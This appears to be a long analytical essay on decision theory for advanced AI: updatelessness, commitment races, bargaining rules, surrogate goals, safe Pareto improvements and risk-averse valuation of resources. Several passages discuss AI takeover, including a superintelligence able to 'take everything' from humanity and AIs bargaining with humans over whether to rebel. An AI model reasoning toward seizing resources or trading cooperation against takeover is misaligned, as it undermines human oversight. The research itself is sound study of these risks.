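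Suppose an agent plays Chicken against a rival that moves first but predicts the agent's policy perfectly. The agent plans to drive on no matter what the rival does, and expects any rival to predict this and swerve. Instead, the rival drives on. The agent then thinks for the first time of a stubborn rival, one that drives on no matter what it predicts. A *closed-minded* agent would ignore this new idea, stick to its plan and crash.

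An open-minded agent asks what probability, *c*, it should have given to stubborn rivals. Always driving on is worth 1 against an ordinary rival and −10 against a stubborn one, which averages to 1 − 11*c*. Swerving once the rival drives on is worth −1 against both, so it is the better policy when *c* is above 2/11, or about 18%. An agent that decides *c* should have been 25% therefore swerves, while one that decides on 10% drives on and crashes.

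The agent can work out that this rival is stubborn, because an ordinary one would have swerved, but at 10% it still crashes. An agent that updated would swerve in either case. Open-mindedness corrects gaps in the agent's initial beliefs, but the agent still judges its policy as if it did not know which rival it had met.

The proposal leaves open how to choose *c*. An agent that treats the two kinds of rival as equally likely sets *c* at 50% and swerves. Another might consider how often evolution or training produces stubborn agents, and arrive at 10%. Two open-minded agents with the same experiences and hypotheses could therefore act differently because they set probabilities by different principles.

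Rivals can also exploit an open-minded agent. If the agent will swerve once it thinks of stubborn rivals, an ordinary rival can drive on just to make it think of them. Macé and colleagues accept this, because an agent that had considered stubborn rivals from the start would have made the same choice. They also describe a version of the agent that doesn't revise its policy when doing so would let others exploit it, but they think this version gives too much weight to avoiding exploitation.

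Daniel Kokotajlo, who wrote *The Commitment Races problem*, replied that the original problem would return in a new form, because agents could compete to behave in unexpected ways so that others would revise their initial beliefs and give in. The counterargument that a fully aware agent would have given in too may be correct, but it would not stop that competition.

### Lizards and other imaginary worlds

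Thinking of new hypotheses is not enough if an agent gives too much weight to bad ones. In 2024, Abram Demski defended a related form of open-mindedness, arguing that an updateless agent with a wide range of initial beliefs might never really learn. LessWrong's *Open-Minded Updatelessness* describes the general aim as allowing some changes in probabilities without fully updating on evidence.

Demski imagines a world of lizards who richly reward any agent whose policy is to act as an updating agent would. Suppose an agent initially gives a 1% probability to living in the lizards' world, where refusing counterfactual muggings would earn it $1 million, and a 99% probability to living on Earth, where a policy of paying is worth $4,950. Refusing is worth $10,000 on average and paying only about $4,900, so the agent refuses. It will go on refusing even after it confirms that it lives on Earth,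 whereas an agent that updated would then stop caring about the lizards.

One objection is that other imaginary worlds might reward the opposite conduct. Demski accepted that the original argument had overstated the problem, but doubted that the opposing rewards would cancel out completely. In this example, if lizards with opposite tastes shared the 1%, the agent would still refuse as long as about three-quarters of it went to the lizards who like updating.

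Wei Dai objected that ordinary agents can have the same trouble. An agent that starts out fairly sure that a god will reward it after death for not eating apples may never eat one. On this view, an agent only needs to start with reasonable probabilities. Demski thinks the problem is worse for updateless agents. A hypothesis can keep influencing them even after the evidence has refuted it, so their initial probabilities need to be much better.

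Demski also considers a predictor that returns every week to ask for another $100, always because of the same coin toss. An updateless agent pays $5,200 a year, for as long as the predictor keeps coming, to benefit a version of itself that never existed. Demski suspects that many people who would pay once would eventually stop. An agent could also pay at first and stop later if it acted on beliefs that lag behind the evidence but eventually catch up.

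Another approach treats the possible worlds as parties to a bargain. Suppose the predictor will come five times and the agent has $500. Paying every time has the highest expected value, but it leaves the agent with nothing if the coin landed tails. If the agent maximises the product of what it would have after tails and after heads, it pays twice, which leaves it with $300 after tails or $20,500 after heads. Soto objected that an agent still cannot both update and not update on any one decision. Demski agreed, but pointed out that over many decisions it can get some of the benefits of each.

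### Letting hypotheses bargain

Demski developed the bargaining idea in *Geometric UDT* (2025) with the example of an AI that is unsure what humans value. It starts with a 50% probability that they value puppies and 50% that they value rainbows, and it will learn which is true within seconds. Filling the universe with rainbows is worth 100 if humans value rainbows. Puppies are harder to produce, so filling it with puppies is worth 90 if humans value puppies.

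If humans care only about what happens in the actual world, the AI's best policy is to find out whether they value rainbows or puppies and make those, which is worth 95 on average. But suppose they care just as much about what the AI would have done if they had valued the other one. Making rainbows in both cases is then worth 200 if humans value rainbows and nothing if they value puppies, or 100 on average. Making whatever humans value is still worth 95. An updateless AI would therefore make rainbows even after learning that humans value puppies.

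Under Demski's proposal, the AI starts from what an updating agent would do and departs from it only if no hypothesis loses. Among the policies that meet this condition, it chooses the one that maximises the product of the hypotheses' gains. Here, any extra rainbows would come at the expense of puppies, so the AI makes whatever humans turn out to value. One critic replied that if people care equally about both cases, the AI should make rainbows because they take fewer resources to make. Demski's concern was that this completely ignores people's true values if they value puppies. The proposal also works badly when some hypotheses are exact opposites. Any gain for one is then a loss for the other, so the product of the gains is always zero and the AI has no reason to choose improvements that would benefit all the other hypotheses.

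### Whether evidence can undo the choice

An updateless agent may not want to correct bad initial beliefs. Suppose the agent that started with a 0.5% probability of heads could rewrite itself so that it pays. It would not, because by its initial beliefs the rewrite would lose $49.50 on average, and further evidence about the coin would not change its decision. An open-minded agent might do so, but only if a new hypothesis or a better principle for setting probabilities led it to revise the 0.5%.

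How early this matters depends on whether the agent can reflect before it fixes its starting point. If it can, it might first rule out lizards and work out the relevant mathematics, but it would still have to choose how much weight to give stubborn rivals or predictors that reward refusal before knowing which it would meet. Another agent could reflect just as carefully, choose different weights, and keep acting differently even after both had seen all the evidence.

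## Races to make binding commitments first

If an agent can gain an advantage by fixing its policy before it learns about a rival, the rival has the same reason to hurry. Daniel Kokotajlo warns in *The Commitment Races problem* (2019) that agents may bind themselves before they understand their situation, and so lock in a result that is terrible for all of them.

Kokotajlo calls agents both bullies and cowards if they care only about the consequences of their choices, and not about how they came to face those choices. Such an agent will threaten others if it expects them to give in rather than retaliate. It will also give in to a credible threat if resisting would have worse consequences, so others have a reason to threaten it.

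### Why committing first can win

In the earlier game of Chicken, if A throws its steering wheel out of the window and B sees this, B must either swerve, which is worth −1 to it, or crash, which is worth −10, so it swerves. A wins by giving up the option to swerve. But if both drivers throw out their wheels at the same moment, they crash.

B loses because it saw what A did. Similarly, a blackmailer gains nothing by writing to someone who is known never to open letters. An agent that is free to ignore a weather forecast can't be hurt by learning it, but it can be hurt by learning of a rival's threat, which the rival may have made only because it expected the agent to find out.

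Which agent counts as first therefore depends on how much each knows about the other when it chooses, and it need not be the one that commits earlier in time. Suppose A commits on Monday and B commits on Friday, having learned nothing about A. B did not move second in the relevant sense, because A's commitment had no influence on it. If B instead correctly predicts in 2030 that A will make a commitment in 2040, and gives way at once, then A has won the race ten years before committing.

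People rarely manage to make commitments of this kind. Kokotajlo mentions a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and imagines how badly that could have gone if she could have bound herself to it. A software agent could bind itself by rewriting its code. If rivals can read the code, they can see that the agent isn't bluffing.

Kokotajlo argues that a superintelligence that sees the danger might still commit too soon, because each agent gains by committing a little sooner than the others, although all would benefit from more thought. The agents might therefore commit while they are still less wise than people are about such matters. Kokotajlo argues that the stakes justify much more work on preventing disaster, but does not claim that disaster is the most likely result.

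### Two ideas of a fair bargain

Even agents that want only to protect themselves from bullies could end up at war. In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems think briefly about game theory and then rewrite themselves to punish anyone who demands more than a fair share. Their ideas of what is fair differ slightly, so when they meet many years later, each treats the other as a bully.

Suppose A and B must divide a resource, and neither gets anything if they fail to agree. A values a share *x* at *x*. B values the remainder at √(1 − *x*), so each equal increase in B's share adds less value than the one before, and half the resource is worth 71% as much to B as all of it.

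The Nash bargaining solution maximises the product of the two parties' gains, *x*√(1 − *x*), which gives A a share of 0.667 and B a share of 0.333. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each party the same fraction of the most it could get. Each values the whole resource at 1, so the rule requires *x* = √(1 − *x*). That gives A 0.618 and B 0.382, which B also values at 0.618.

| A's rule | B's rule | A demands | B demands | Total |
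|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | Nash | 0.667 | 0.333 | 1 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | Kalai-Smorodinsky | 0.618 | 0.382 | 1 |
| Nash | Kalai-Smorodinsky | 0.667 | 0.382 | 1.05 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | Nash | 0.618 | 0.333 | 0.95 |

If each agent has committed to the rule that favours it, they cannot both get what they demand, and they lose everything in a dispute over 5% of the resource.

The agents could not learn which rule is right from more evidence about the resource. Suppose a law prevents A from ever holding more than 0.7. The Nash solution still gives A 0.667, because the law removes only divisions that it would not have produced anyway. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution now gives A only 0.497, because the most A could get has fallen. Two equally clever agents could disagree about whether it is fair for a limit that A would not have reached to reduce its share.

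### Separating philosophy from ambition

A race can start without any philosophical disagreement. In a 2026 research agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing conflict between AI systems, describes two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource. Each needs time to verify what the other has done, so both may lock in the demand before discovering that the other has too. They could do this even if they agreed that an even split is fair, because each wants more. Each also has a reason not to promise to back down if the demands clash, because a rival that knew of this promise could safely demand more.

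In the worked case, different ideas of fairness cause conflict in only one of the four combinations of rules. The agents' demands would clash a quarter of the time if each sincerely adopted a rule by tossing a coin, but every time if each picked the rule that gave it more. To tell a sincere agent from an opportunistic one, we could ask what it would demand in the other's position. A sincere believer in the Nash solution would accept 0.333 if it had B's values.

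Small differences in what agents believe about each other can matter more than their ideas of fairness. Suppose A can either insist on 0.667 or settle for 0.618, which B would certainly accept. Insisting has the higher expected value only if the chance that B has committed to refusing is below about 7%. B's threshold is almost the same. If each thinks there is a 5% chance that the other has committed to refusing, both insist and get nothing. If each thinks the chance is 10%, both settle, with a little left over to share.

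Decision theory matters when agents commit without seeing each other's choice. Suppose two agents are dividing a resource and each must demand either 60% or 40% of it, with both getting nothing if both demand 60%. An agent using causal decision theory (CDT) that thinks its rival is 80% likely to demand 40% expects to get 48% by demanding 60%, so it demands 60%. An agent using evidential decision theory (EDT) that thinks its rival is 80% likely to make the same choice as itself expects only 12% from demanding 60%, so it demands 40%. This difference disappears once a rival's commitment is visible. In a game of chicken, if one driver has already thrown out its steering wheel, the other will swerve whether it uses CDT or EDT, although an updateless agent might drive on.

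### Reputation

People often resist everyday threats to avoid inviting more of them. Suppose a child can hand over $5 of lunch money or resist at a cost equivalent to $50. If giving in means paying again every school day, resisting is cheaper after ten days. Kokotajlo accepts that when the stakes are low, concern for reputation usually outweighs the immediate benefit of giving in.

It may protect a superintelligence less well. A threat could be so destructive that no later benefit would make up for resisting it, and an agent might not expect to meet other powerful agents that would take advantage of its weakness. If two agents are deciding once and for all who controls most of a solar system, there may be no later encounter. Repeated dealings don't guarantee fairness either, because many patterns of behaviour can be stable in long-running games, including some in which one side regularly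 exploits the other.

### Agreeing on one rule

Another hope is that sufficiently intelligent agents would all arrive at the same way of bargaining. Some research on AI cooperation seems to support this. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes programs that can read each other's code and use mathematical proofs to decide whether to cooperate. Two such programs can cooperate even if their code differs, and neither ever cooperates with a program that defects against it.

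DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, argues that this solves a different problem. In the prisoner's dilemma, both sides would accept mutual cooperation and need only a way to guarantee it. CDT agents can use such programs too, because a program written to cooperate with cooperators causes a rival that reads it to cooperate. In Chicken, or when dividing a resource, the two sides want different agreements, so being able to guarantee one doesn't tell them which to choose.

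DiGiovanni also doubts that agents would converge on a single rule in time, because they may have to bargain long before they reach their full capability. Even agents that follow the same decision theory could model the situation differently or pay attention to different evidence about each other. Experience may not correct these differences, because the best way to bargain depends on the other agent. An agent learns to demand a lot if it has met mostly timid rivals and to compromise if it has met stubborn ones.

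DiGiovanni still expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, partly because more rivals will accept a fair demand than an unfair one. The objection is only to arguments that they would almost certainly avoid it.

### Refusing some unfair offers

An agent could also allow for its rival having a different idea of fairness. In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, Yudkowsky (2013) suggests accepting an unfair bargain only if the other side also does worse than it would have done under a fair one. In his example, two agents get 12 points each if they cooperate throughout and 8 each if they never do. If the rival proposes taking 14 and leaving the agent 9, the agent should refuse, or everyone will make it the same offer. But the agent can accept 10 if the rival gets 11, because the rival then gets less than the fair 12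 and gains nothing by rejecting the fair bargain.

Mikhail Samin (2024), in *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them*, develops a version that uses chance, which he takes from Yudkowsky's fiction. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide $10, and both get nothing if the other player refuses. Suppose the fair division is $5 each, but the proposer offers $4 and keeps $6. The responder should accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. The proposer then expects slightly less than $5, so it would have done better to make a fair offer, but the responder still gets $4 most of the time. Similarly, people almost always accept $5 and reject lower offers more often the lower they are, according to an online article on the *ultimatum game*.

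In the worked case, A believes in the Nash solution and B has committed to demanding 0.382, which B values at 0.618. A thinks B deserves a share that B would value at 0.577. A should therefore accept B's demand with a probability just under 0.577/0.618, or about 93%. This reduces the chance of failure from 100% to about 7%, without rewarding B for its demand.

This is a large improvement, but a 7% chance of losing everything is still high, and an agent that had ten such disputes would have about an even chance of at least one failure. The method also requires the agent to know roughly how much its rival values each outcome. If it has no idea, Samin advises it to refuse. One commenter objects that nobody should refuse to swerve when a boulder rolls towards their car, and that agents would therefore gain by making themselves look like boulders. Samin answers that an agent should give way to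 natural boulders but not to those made to influence drivers. This rule works only if the agent can tell the two apart.

Second offers also cause difficulty. Suppose a proposer first offers $1 of the $10, then offers $5 if the responder refuses. If the responder accepts the first offer half the time, the proposer gets $7 on average. Samin suggests rejecting early offers, explaining the policy, and using chance to decide whether to accept only on the final offer.

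A more basic objection is that the method deters only rivals that take it into account before they commit. The agent chose its policy without regard to its rival's demand so that the rival would adapt. The rival can reason in the same way, make a high demand first and hope that the agent adapts. DiGiovanni points out that such a demand could be the rival's best choice given what it believed at the time, even if it later proves disastrous. Samin shows how an agent can avoid rewarding threats, but others may still make them.

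### Safe Pareto improvements

Some researchers now try to make failed bargaining less destructive instead of looking for a rule that everyone would accept. A *safe Pareto improvement* is a change in how agents bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off, whatever strategies they started with. The idea grew out of *surrogate goals*, which Caspar Oesterheld proposed in 2016 and Tobias Baumann named in 2017, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer published a formal theory in 2022.

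Suppose a rival might threaten to bomb A's factories unless A pays. A could build a successor that dislikes something harmless, such as the rival burning a pile of its own banknotes, slightly more than losing its factories. If burning the money costs the rival no more than bombing would, it will threaten that instead. The successor pays about as often as A would have, but when it refuses and the rival carries out the threat, the factories survive. The rival would go back to threatening the factories if the successor cared much less about the banknotes, and the successor would give in too often if it cared much more.

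Agents can also agree in advance on what to do if their demands clash. In one of the Center on Long-Term Risk's examples, two agents are negotiating over which values to give a successor. A demands 50% of the influence, and B demands 80% and will trigger a doomsday device if A refuses. They could keep these demands but add a clause saying that if negotiation fails, they will have an ordinary struggle for power without doomsday devices. The clause would take effect only if both agents had it. Both would do better than if B had used the device. They could also agree to simulate a war and accept its result.

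The agenda mentions a 2024 result by DiGiovanni and co-authors, in which the fallback leaves neither side worse off than if it had conceded completely. In the worked case, A would get the 0.618 that B's demand leaves for it, and B would get the 0.333 that A's demand leaves. They would waste only the remaining 5% of the resource. The waste is deliberate because if the fallback gave an agent more than it would get by conceding, the agent might gain by making demands that it knew would clash.

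Stuart Armstrong had suggested the same division in the discussion of Yudkowsky's post, proposing that each side get what the other thinks it deserves. Critics objected that if A raised its demand to 0.9, it would still get 0.618, while B would get only 0.1. A could therefore punish B without losing anything, and might threaten to do so.

A related worry, central to the 2026 agenda, is that an agent (A) may demand more if it expects failed bargaining to do less damage, so its rival (B) may refuse to take part. One remedy is for A to make the same demand whether or not B takes part. This might not be enough, because A could demand 60% in both cases but would have demanded only 50% if it had known from the start that B would not take part. The researchers have not settled which comparison matters. Agents might also disagree about which safe Pareto improvement to use, which would recreate the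 original dispute. The 2024 result avoids these problems only under some assumptions, for example that agents commit independently and can verify what their rivals would have done in other circumstances.

Safe Pareto improvements do not require agents to agree about fairness, but their success may depend on other philosophical priors. The agenda lists an AI's attitudes to decision theory among the things that could affect whether it wants to take part, and warns that later systems may not correct the attitudes they inherit. A surrogate goal may work only if an agent adopts it before making any other bargaining commitments. Otherwise, the agent sets its demands before it cares about the banknotes, when it would lose nothing if its rival burned them.

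Developers could also rule out these methods by accident. For example, they might forbid an AI to change its values without human approval, as a precaution. If a war between AIs then killed everyone who could give approval, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks advanced AIs will probably use safe Pareto improvements anyway, but not with overwhelming probability. It has found current models mostly poor at reasoning about these improvements, and plans to look for cases in which models endorse commitments that would rule them out. *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes how to test for this.

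### Whether a superintelligence could easily solve the problem

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argues that agents have no real need to hurry. An agent must commit before it simulates its rivals in enough detail to read their commitments, and before its own reasoning becomes too complex for them to simulate. Neither deadline is pressing, so it can think carefully about what to demand before looking at its rivals.

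The essay also describes commitments that would limit the damage from small mistakes. Suppose two agents each demand 51% of a pie. Each has committed to destroy anything the other takes above 49%, plus another half a percentage point of the other's share for every point its own share falls below 51%. Each ends up with 47%. If both had demanded 49%, they would have lost nothing, because each would also have a backup commitment for dividing the unclaimed 2%.

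But the losses grow quickly as the demands overlap more. If both agents demand 60% and follow the same kind of rule, each gets 20%, and if both demand two-thirds, they get nothing. In the worked case, A would get about 57% of the resource and B about 28%, so a dispute over 5% would destroy 15%. The proposal therefore works well only if the demands nearly match. Its author expected superintelligent agents to guess each other's demands accurately enough, but that is close to assuming that they agree about fairness.

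The author began to have doubts within a day. On 13 April 2025, they gave the solution a 75% chance of working, because an agent might accidentally imagine its rival accurately enough for the rival's threats to influence it. Three days later, they described a possibly fatal flaw. An agent that refuses all threats might add an exception for rivals that committed without knowing about the exception. This seems to benefit the agent, because it avoids a disaster whenever it meets such a rival, and the exception can't have encouraged a rival that didn't know about it. But if other agents reason the same way, those that commit blindly will win after all, and the race begins again. The author still thought the solution might stop a small overlap from turning into a disaster.

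A commenter offered a different defence, that refusing an unfair offer from a rival that has turned itself into a "rock" punishes its earlier decision to become one. If potential rocks foresee the refusal, fewer of them will become rocks. But this would not deter a rival that commits without considering whether it will be refused.

### When a race can happen

A race requires rivals that are roughly equal in power, or that can at least do each other serious harm. Suppose A would win a fight with probability *w*, and fighting would destroy a fraction *d* of the resource. If both value the resource in proportion to their share, A expects *w*(1 − *d*) from a fight and B expects (1 − *w*)(1 − *d*), which leaves *d* to bargain over. If they are evenly matched and war would destroy 80% of the resource, each expects 10% from fighting, and they have 80% to bargain over. If A would win 99% of the time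 and war would destroy 1% of the resource, A expects about 98% from fighting, and they have only 1% to bargain over. A much weaker agent can still take part in a race if it has something like a doomsday device.

The agents must also be able to make credible commitments. If they can't, a threat to destroy everything is probably a bluff, and both sides can reconsider when the time comes. Greater openness lets agents verify cooperative promises, but it also makes their threats believable.

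The final condition is that the agents must bind themselves before they can check what their rivals have done. If A and B could compare their demands of 0.667 and 0.382 before either became binding, they would notice the overlap and could negotiate, perhaps by agreeing to share resources before either knew who would come out ahead. If they can't, an assumption about fairness or strangers can change one of the first things a superintelligence does. The change may also be permanent, because a commitment that the agent could easily undo would not influence its rivals.

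In the comments on the 2025 essay, its author says that a superintelligence facing only humanity would not need to bargain for a share, because it could take everything. Its early actions would then be the same whether it believed in the Nash or the Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining solution. It might still expect to meet another civilisation's superintelligence in a million years, but it would have plenty of time to consider what to demand. It would have a reason to hurry only if it thought that distant agents were already predicting its choices and that this should influence what it does. A CDT agent would ignore distant agents it could never affect, while an EDT or updateless agent might race to make commitments before they do.

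## Dividing future resources before the winner is known

Rivals that don't know which of them will win may prefer to share the future's resources rather than compete for them. An offer to share could be one of the first a superintelligence receives. Whether it accepts depends partly on how much more it values having all the resources than having half, and more evidence about the resources would not settle that.

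### An even split or a gamble

In an example from Forethought's paper on early agreements, the United States and China each have a 50% chance of gaining a decisive advantage. The winner will control 10,000 units of resources and the loser will have 1. Before they know who will win, they can agree to take 5,000 units each. Forethought thinks the reasoning could also cover companies, groups or individuals, but applying it to a superintelligence goes beyond the paper.

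We can compare the deal with the gamble by finding the gamble's *certainty equivalent*, the guaranteed amount that an agent values as much as the gamble. Forethought assumes that both sides value resources logarithmically, so that each tenfold increase adds the same value. On this scale, 1 unit is worth 0, 100 units are worth 2 and 10,000 units are worth 4. The gamble is worth 2 on average, so its certainty equivalent is 100 units, one-fiftieth of what the deal offers.

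An agent with linear value, which counts every unit equally, values the gamble at 5,000.5 units. That is half a unit more than the deal, so it is almost indifferent. If its chance of winning rises to 60%, the gamble is worth 6,000.4 units to it and it refuses the deal. The logarithmic agent values the 60% gamble at about 251 units and still accepts the deal.

The table adds two ways of valuing *r* units. In the last row, value never exceeds 1, however many resources the agent has.

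| Value of *r* units | Gamble's worth at a 50% chance | At a 60% chance | At a 99% chance | Agent accepts 5,000 if its chance is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: *r* | 5,000.5 | 6,000.4 | 9,900 | just under 50% |
| Square root: √*r* | 2,550 | 3,648 | 9,803 | 70% |
| Logarithmic: log *r* | 100 | 251 | 9,120 | 92% |
| Bounded: 1 − e^(−*r*/100) | 70 | 93 | 462 | almost 100% |

The linear agent may still accept a better offer. At even odds against a logarithmic rival, it needs just over 5,000 units to accept a split and its rival needs just over 100, so both would gain from taking 9,000 and 1,000 respectively. Two linear agents that agree about the odds have nothing to gain from any split, because the amounts they expect to win add up to 10,001.

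These calculations assume that competing destroys nothing. If a fight destroyed a fifth of the winner's resources, a gamble with a 60% chance of winning would be worth only 4,800.4 units to the linear agent, so it would accept the even split too.

### Diminishing value and dislike of risk

Some ethical views treat value as linear in resources. Total utilitarianism judges an outcome by the sum of everyone's wellbeing, so a second planet full of happy people adds as much as the first. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, according to Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, so on a linear view an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the possible value. An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible also values resources linearly, provided each unit of resources makes the same number of paperclips.

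With other goals, each additional resource adds less value than the last. An agent that wants to keep one planet safe will spend its first resources on the most important protections and later ones on minor improvements. The value is also bounded if the planet can't be made more than perfectly safe.

The limit could apply to the value of the whole universe or only to the difference that the agent makes. *No Easy Eutopia* argues that views which limit the value of the whole universe are roughly linear in practice, because any one civilisation can affect only a tiny part of that value, and a short enough piece of a curve is almost straight. The same is true if value diminishes without a limit. Suppose the logarithmic agent cares about all resources everywhere, and a million units already exist in places it cannot affect. At a 60% chance of winning, it now values the gamble at about 5,988 units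 instead of 251, so it refuses the even split that it would accept if it counted only the resources it could affect.

The bounded curve in the table is an exception. Adding a million units to every outcome shrinks all the differences in value by the same factor, so the agent's choices stay the same.

An agent might also accept the split because it dislikes risk, even though it thinks 10,000 units are twice as good as 5,000. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) discusses a theory of this kind, developed by the philosopher Lara Buchak, in which a cautious agent gives extra weight to the worse outcomes. Suppose the agent treats a 60% chance of winning as if it were 36%. It then values the gamble at about 3,601 units and accepts the split, as the square-root agent does. But it would still accept if a million units existed elsewhere, while the square-root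 agent would then refuse.

Observers can easily confuse the two motives. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, point out that someone who takes a small guaranteed sum over a chance of a large one may want certainty or may have no use for the extra money. They measured language models' certainty equivalents but did not try to separate these explanations. When the stakes were abstract tokens, newer OpenAI models came close to maximising the expected number of tokens, apparently because they were more inclined to calculate it.

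The same researchers also offered models a bet with even chances of paying half or one and a half times a stated sum, which ranged from $10 to $10 million. An agent with logarithmic utility would accept a guaranteed payment about 13% below the stated sum instead of the bet, however large the sum. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol accepted no less than the full sum at $10 but about 8% less at $10 million, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 accepted 10% less at $10 and 24% less at $10 million. Neither model fits any of the simple curves in the table, and hypothetical bets may not predict what a model would do with real power.

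Developers may be able to choose the curve. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026), Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues trained four open models to match a written description of a risk-averse character, who would value a 50% chance of $100 at about $38. The models became more cautious, although the training worked much better on Google's Gemma than on Alibaba's Qwen. The training was meant to make AI systems prefer deals with humans to rebellion. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) explains the reasoning. An AI that values resources linearly and has a 50% chance of taking over the universe would want more than half of it in return for cooperating. An AI with a bounded curve like the one in the table, measured in dollars, would prefer a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of everything.

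### Why the offer expires

Once one side has won, it has 10,000 units for certain and would be worse off giving any away. The deal is attractive to both sides only while each might still lose.

Forethought measures the surplus from a deal by subtracting both parties' certainty equivalents from the 10,000 units available. For two parties with logarithmic utility, the surplus is 9,800 units at even odds, 6,016 if one side has a 90% chance of winning, and 879 if it has a 99% chance. Some deal is always possible while the result is uncertain, but at 99% the leader would demand at least 91% of the resources.

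Waiting for news reduces the average surplus, even when the odds are uneven. Suppose one side has an 80% chance of winning, which gives a surplus of about 8,409 units. News next month is equally likely to move this chance to 70% or 90%. The surplus would then be 9,353 or 6,016 units, an average of about 7,685. The leader might still want to hold out because it expects its bargaining position to improve. But the weaker side can offer the leader a larger share now, since an early deal leaves more to divide.

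Two agents that value resources linearly lose nothing by waiting until the winner is known, because they had nothing to gain from an earlier deal. How an agent values resources can therefore affect both whether it hurries to negotiate and what terms it accepts.

The calculation also assumes that the parties agree about the odds. If two logarithmic rivals each believe they have a 95% chance of winning, each will want at least about 6,310 units, and no division can satisfy both. If each believes it has a 60% chance, both would still accept an even split, but two linear agents with the same beliefs would not.

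### Trading across possible futures

Parties can also trade when they are unsure how much there will be to share. In one of Forethought's examples, Annie values resources linearly and Bob values them logarithmically. The total is equally likely to be large, giving each of them 100 units, or small, giving each of them 10. They agree that Bob will give Annie 30 units if the total is large and she will give him 8 if it is small.

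| | Large total | Small total | Certainty equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annie without the deal | 100 | 10 | 55 |
| Annie with the deal | 130 | 2 | 66 |
| Bob without the deal | 100 | 10 | 31.6 |
| Bob with the deal | 70 | 18 | 35.5 |

Both parties do better by their own standards because they value resources differently. Forethought calls this a deal about the material stakes. The uncertain event could be, for example, whether governments let private owners buy resources in space.

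A deal about the *normative* stakes divides resources according to the answer to a philosophical question. Suppose Ava and Ben each have 50 units and think there is a 10% chance that a total view of ethics is correct. Ava believes each unit would do 100 times as much good if the total view is correct, while Ben values resources equally either way. Ben promises Ava all 50 of his units if the view is correct, and she promises him 6 of hers if it is not. Ben's expected holdings rise from 50 to 50.4 units, and the good that Ava expects to do rises from 545 to 1,039.6.

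Ava can roughly double her expected impact by trading with Ben, because he has only as much as she does. In a large market she could do better, but she could multiply her impact by only about ten, even if she thought each unit would do a trillion times as much good. This is because a unit she has a 10% chance of receiving trades for about a tenth of a guaranteed one, however much good she thinks it would do.

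Two superintelligences that disagreed about ethics could make such a trade before either had reflected for long, but they would need someone to decide who was right. Forethought suggests using an AI arbiter that both sides trust, agreeing on the question in advance, and including an option to cancel if there is no clear answer. This could work for a question that further thought would resolve, but if a philosophical prior remained unsettled after all the reflection either side could do, the deal would lapse.

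### Keeping the agreement and regretting it

The side that pulls ahead has the most to gain from breaking a resource-sharing agreement, and sanctions or a bad reputation would do little to deter a party that could take everything. Forethought considers several remedies. The two sides could grow at the same pace and retaliate against small violations, but one might develop a decisive technology in secret. They could set an expiry date for the agreement, but might then race to be the stronger side when it expired. They could also make binding commitments through AI systems, or jointly build a force strong enough to punish either of them. These methods would be new and largely untested, and Forethought is unsure whether any would work, though it is more hopeful than not.

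How reliable the agreement must be depends on the agent's values. Suppose an agent has a 40% chance of winning and would be left with 1 unit if its rival broke the agreement. If the agreement were certain to hold, both the linear and the logarithmic agent would accept an even split. Otherwise, the logarithmic agent would accept if the agreement had more than a 43% chance of holding, while the linear agent would need more than 80%.

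Even an agreement that holds could be a mistake. Forethought worries less about parties that regret losing a fair bet than about parties that later realise they reasoned badly. In the 1990s, the Russian government gave citizens vouchers for shares of the national wealth. Most people did not understand the vouchers' value and sold them almost immediately for very little, which left much of the wealth with a few insiders. A new superintelligence might likewise give away half of all future resources because it had not yet thought of a use for them.

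Possible safeguards include tests of whether the parties understand the deal, rules for cancelling deals that were unwise when made, and limits on how much anyone can commit (Forethought mentions 10%). Even a commitment that small can be valuable. If two logarithmic rivals at even odds agree only that the winner will give the loser a tenth of the resources, each one's certainty equivalent rises from 100 units to about 3,000, while the linear agent's stays at about 5,000.

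Forethought concludes that enabling some early deals, with safeguards, is much better than allowing none. It is most enthusiastic about power-sharing between states, partly because a future with several powers would preserve more moral diversity and let those powers trade.

### Tiny chances of enormous gains

The gamble between 10,000 units and 1 has moderate odds, but an agent that values resources linearly will also take gambles that will almost certainly fail. Suppose it can keep 10,000 units or exchange them for a one in ten billion chance of 10¹⁵ units. The gamble is worth 100,000 units on average, so the agent takes it and almost certainly ends up with nothing.

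The logarithmic agent refuses, but it would accept if the prize were a number of units with about 40 billion zeros. The bounded agent in the table refuses however large the prize is, because 10,000 units already give it nearly all the value it can have.

*No Easy Eutopia* has a similar example about civilisation as a whole. One option guarantees a pleasant society that never leaves the solar system. The other gives a 0.001% chance of a future close to the best possible and otherwise leads to extinction. On a linear view, the second is far better, because a 0.001% chance of 20 billion galaxies is equivalent to 200,000 galaxies in expectation. Many people find this fanatical and conclude that value must be bounded.

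But refusing such gambles is also hard to defend. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%, then keeps offering exchanges that each multiply the years by ten and reduce the probability by only 0.1%. After 50,000 exchanges, the ticket has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and the person dies that night.

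Anyone who prefers the first ticket to the last must either reject one of these exchanges or deny that a series of improvements makes things better overall. Beckstead and Thomas call a theory *timid* if it lets an agent reject an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny loss of probability, and *reckless* if it recommends giving up any guaranteed good for a tiny chance of something sufficiently better. They find both kinds of theory implausible.

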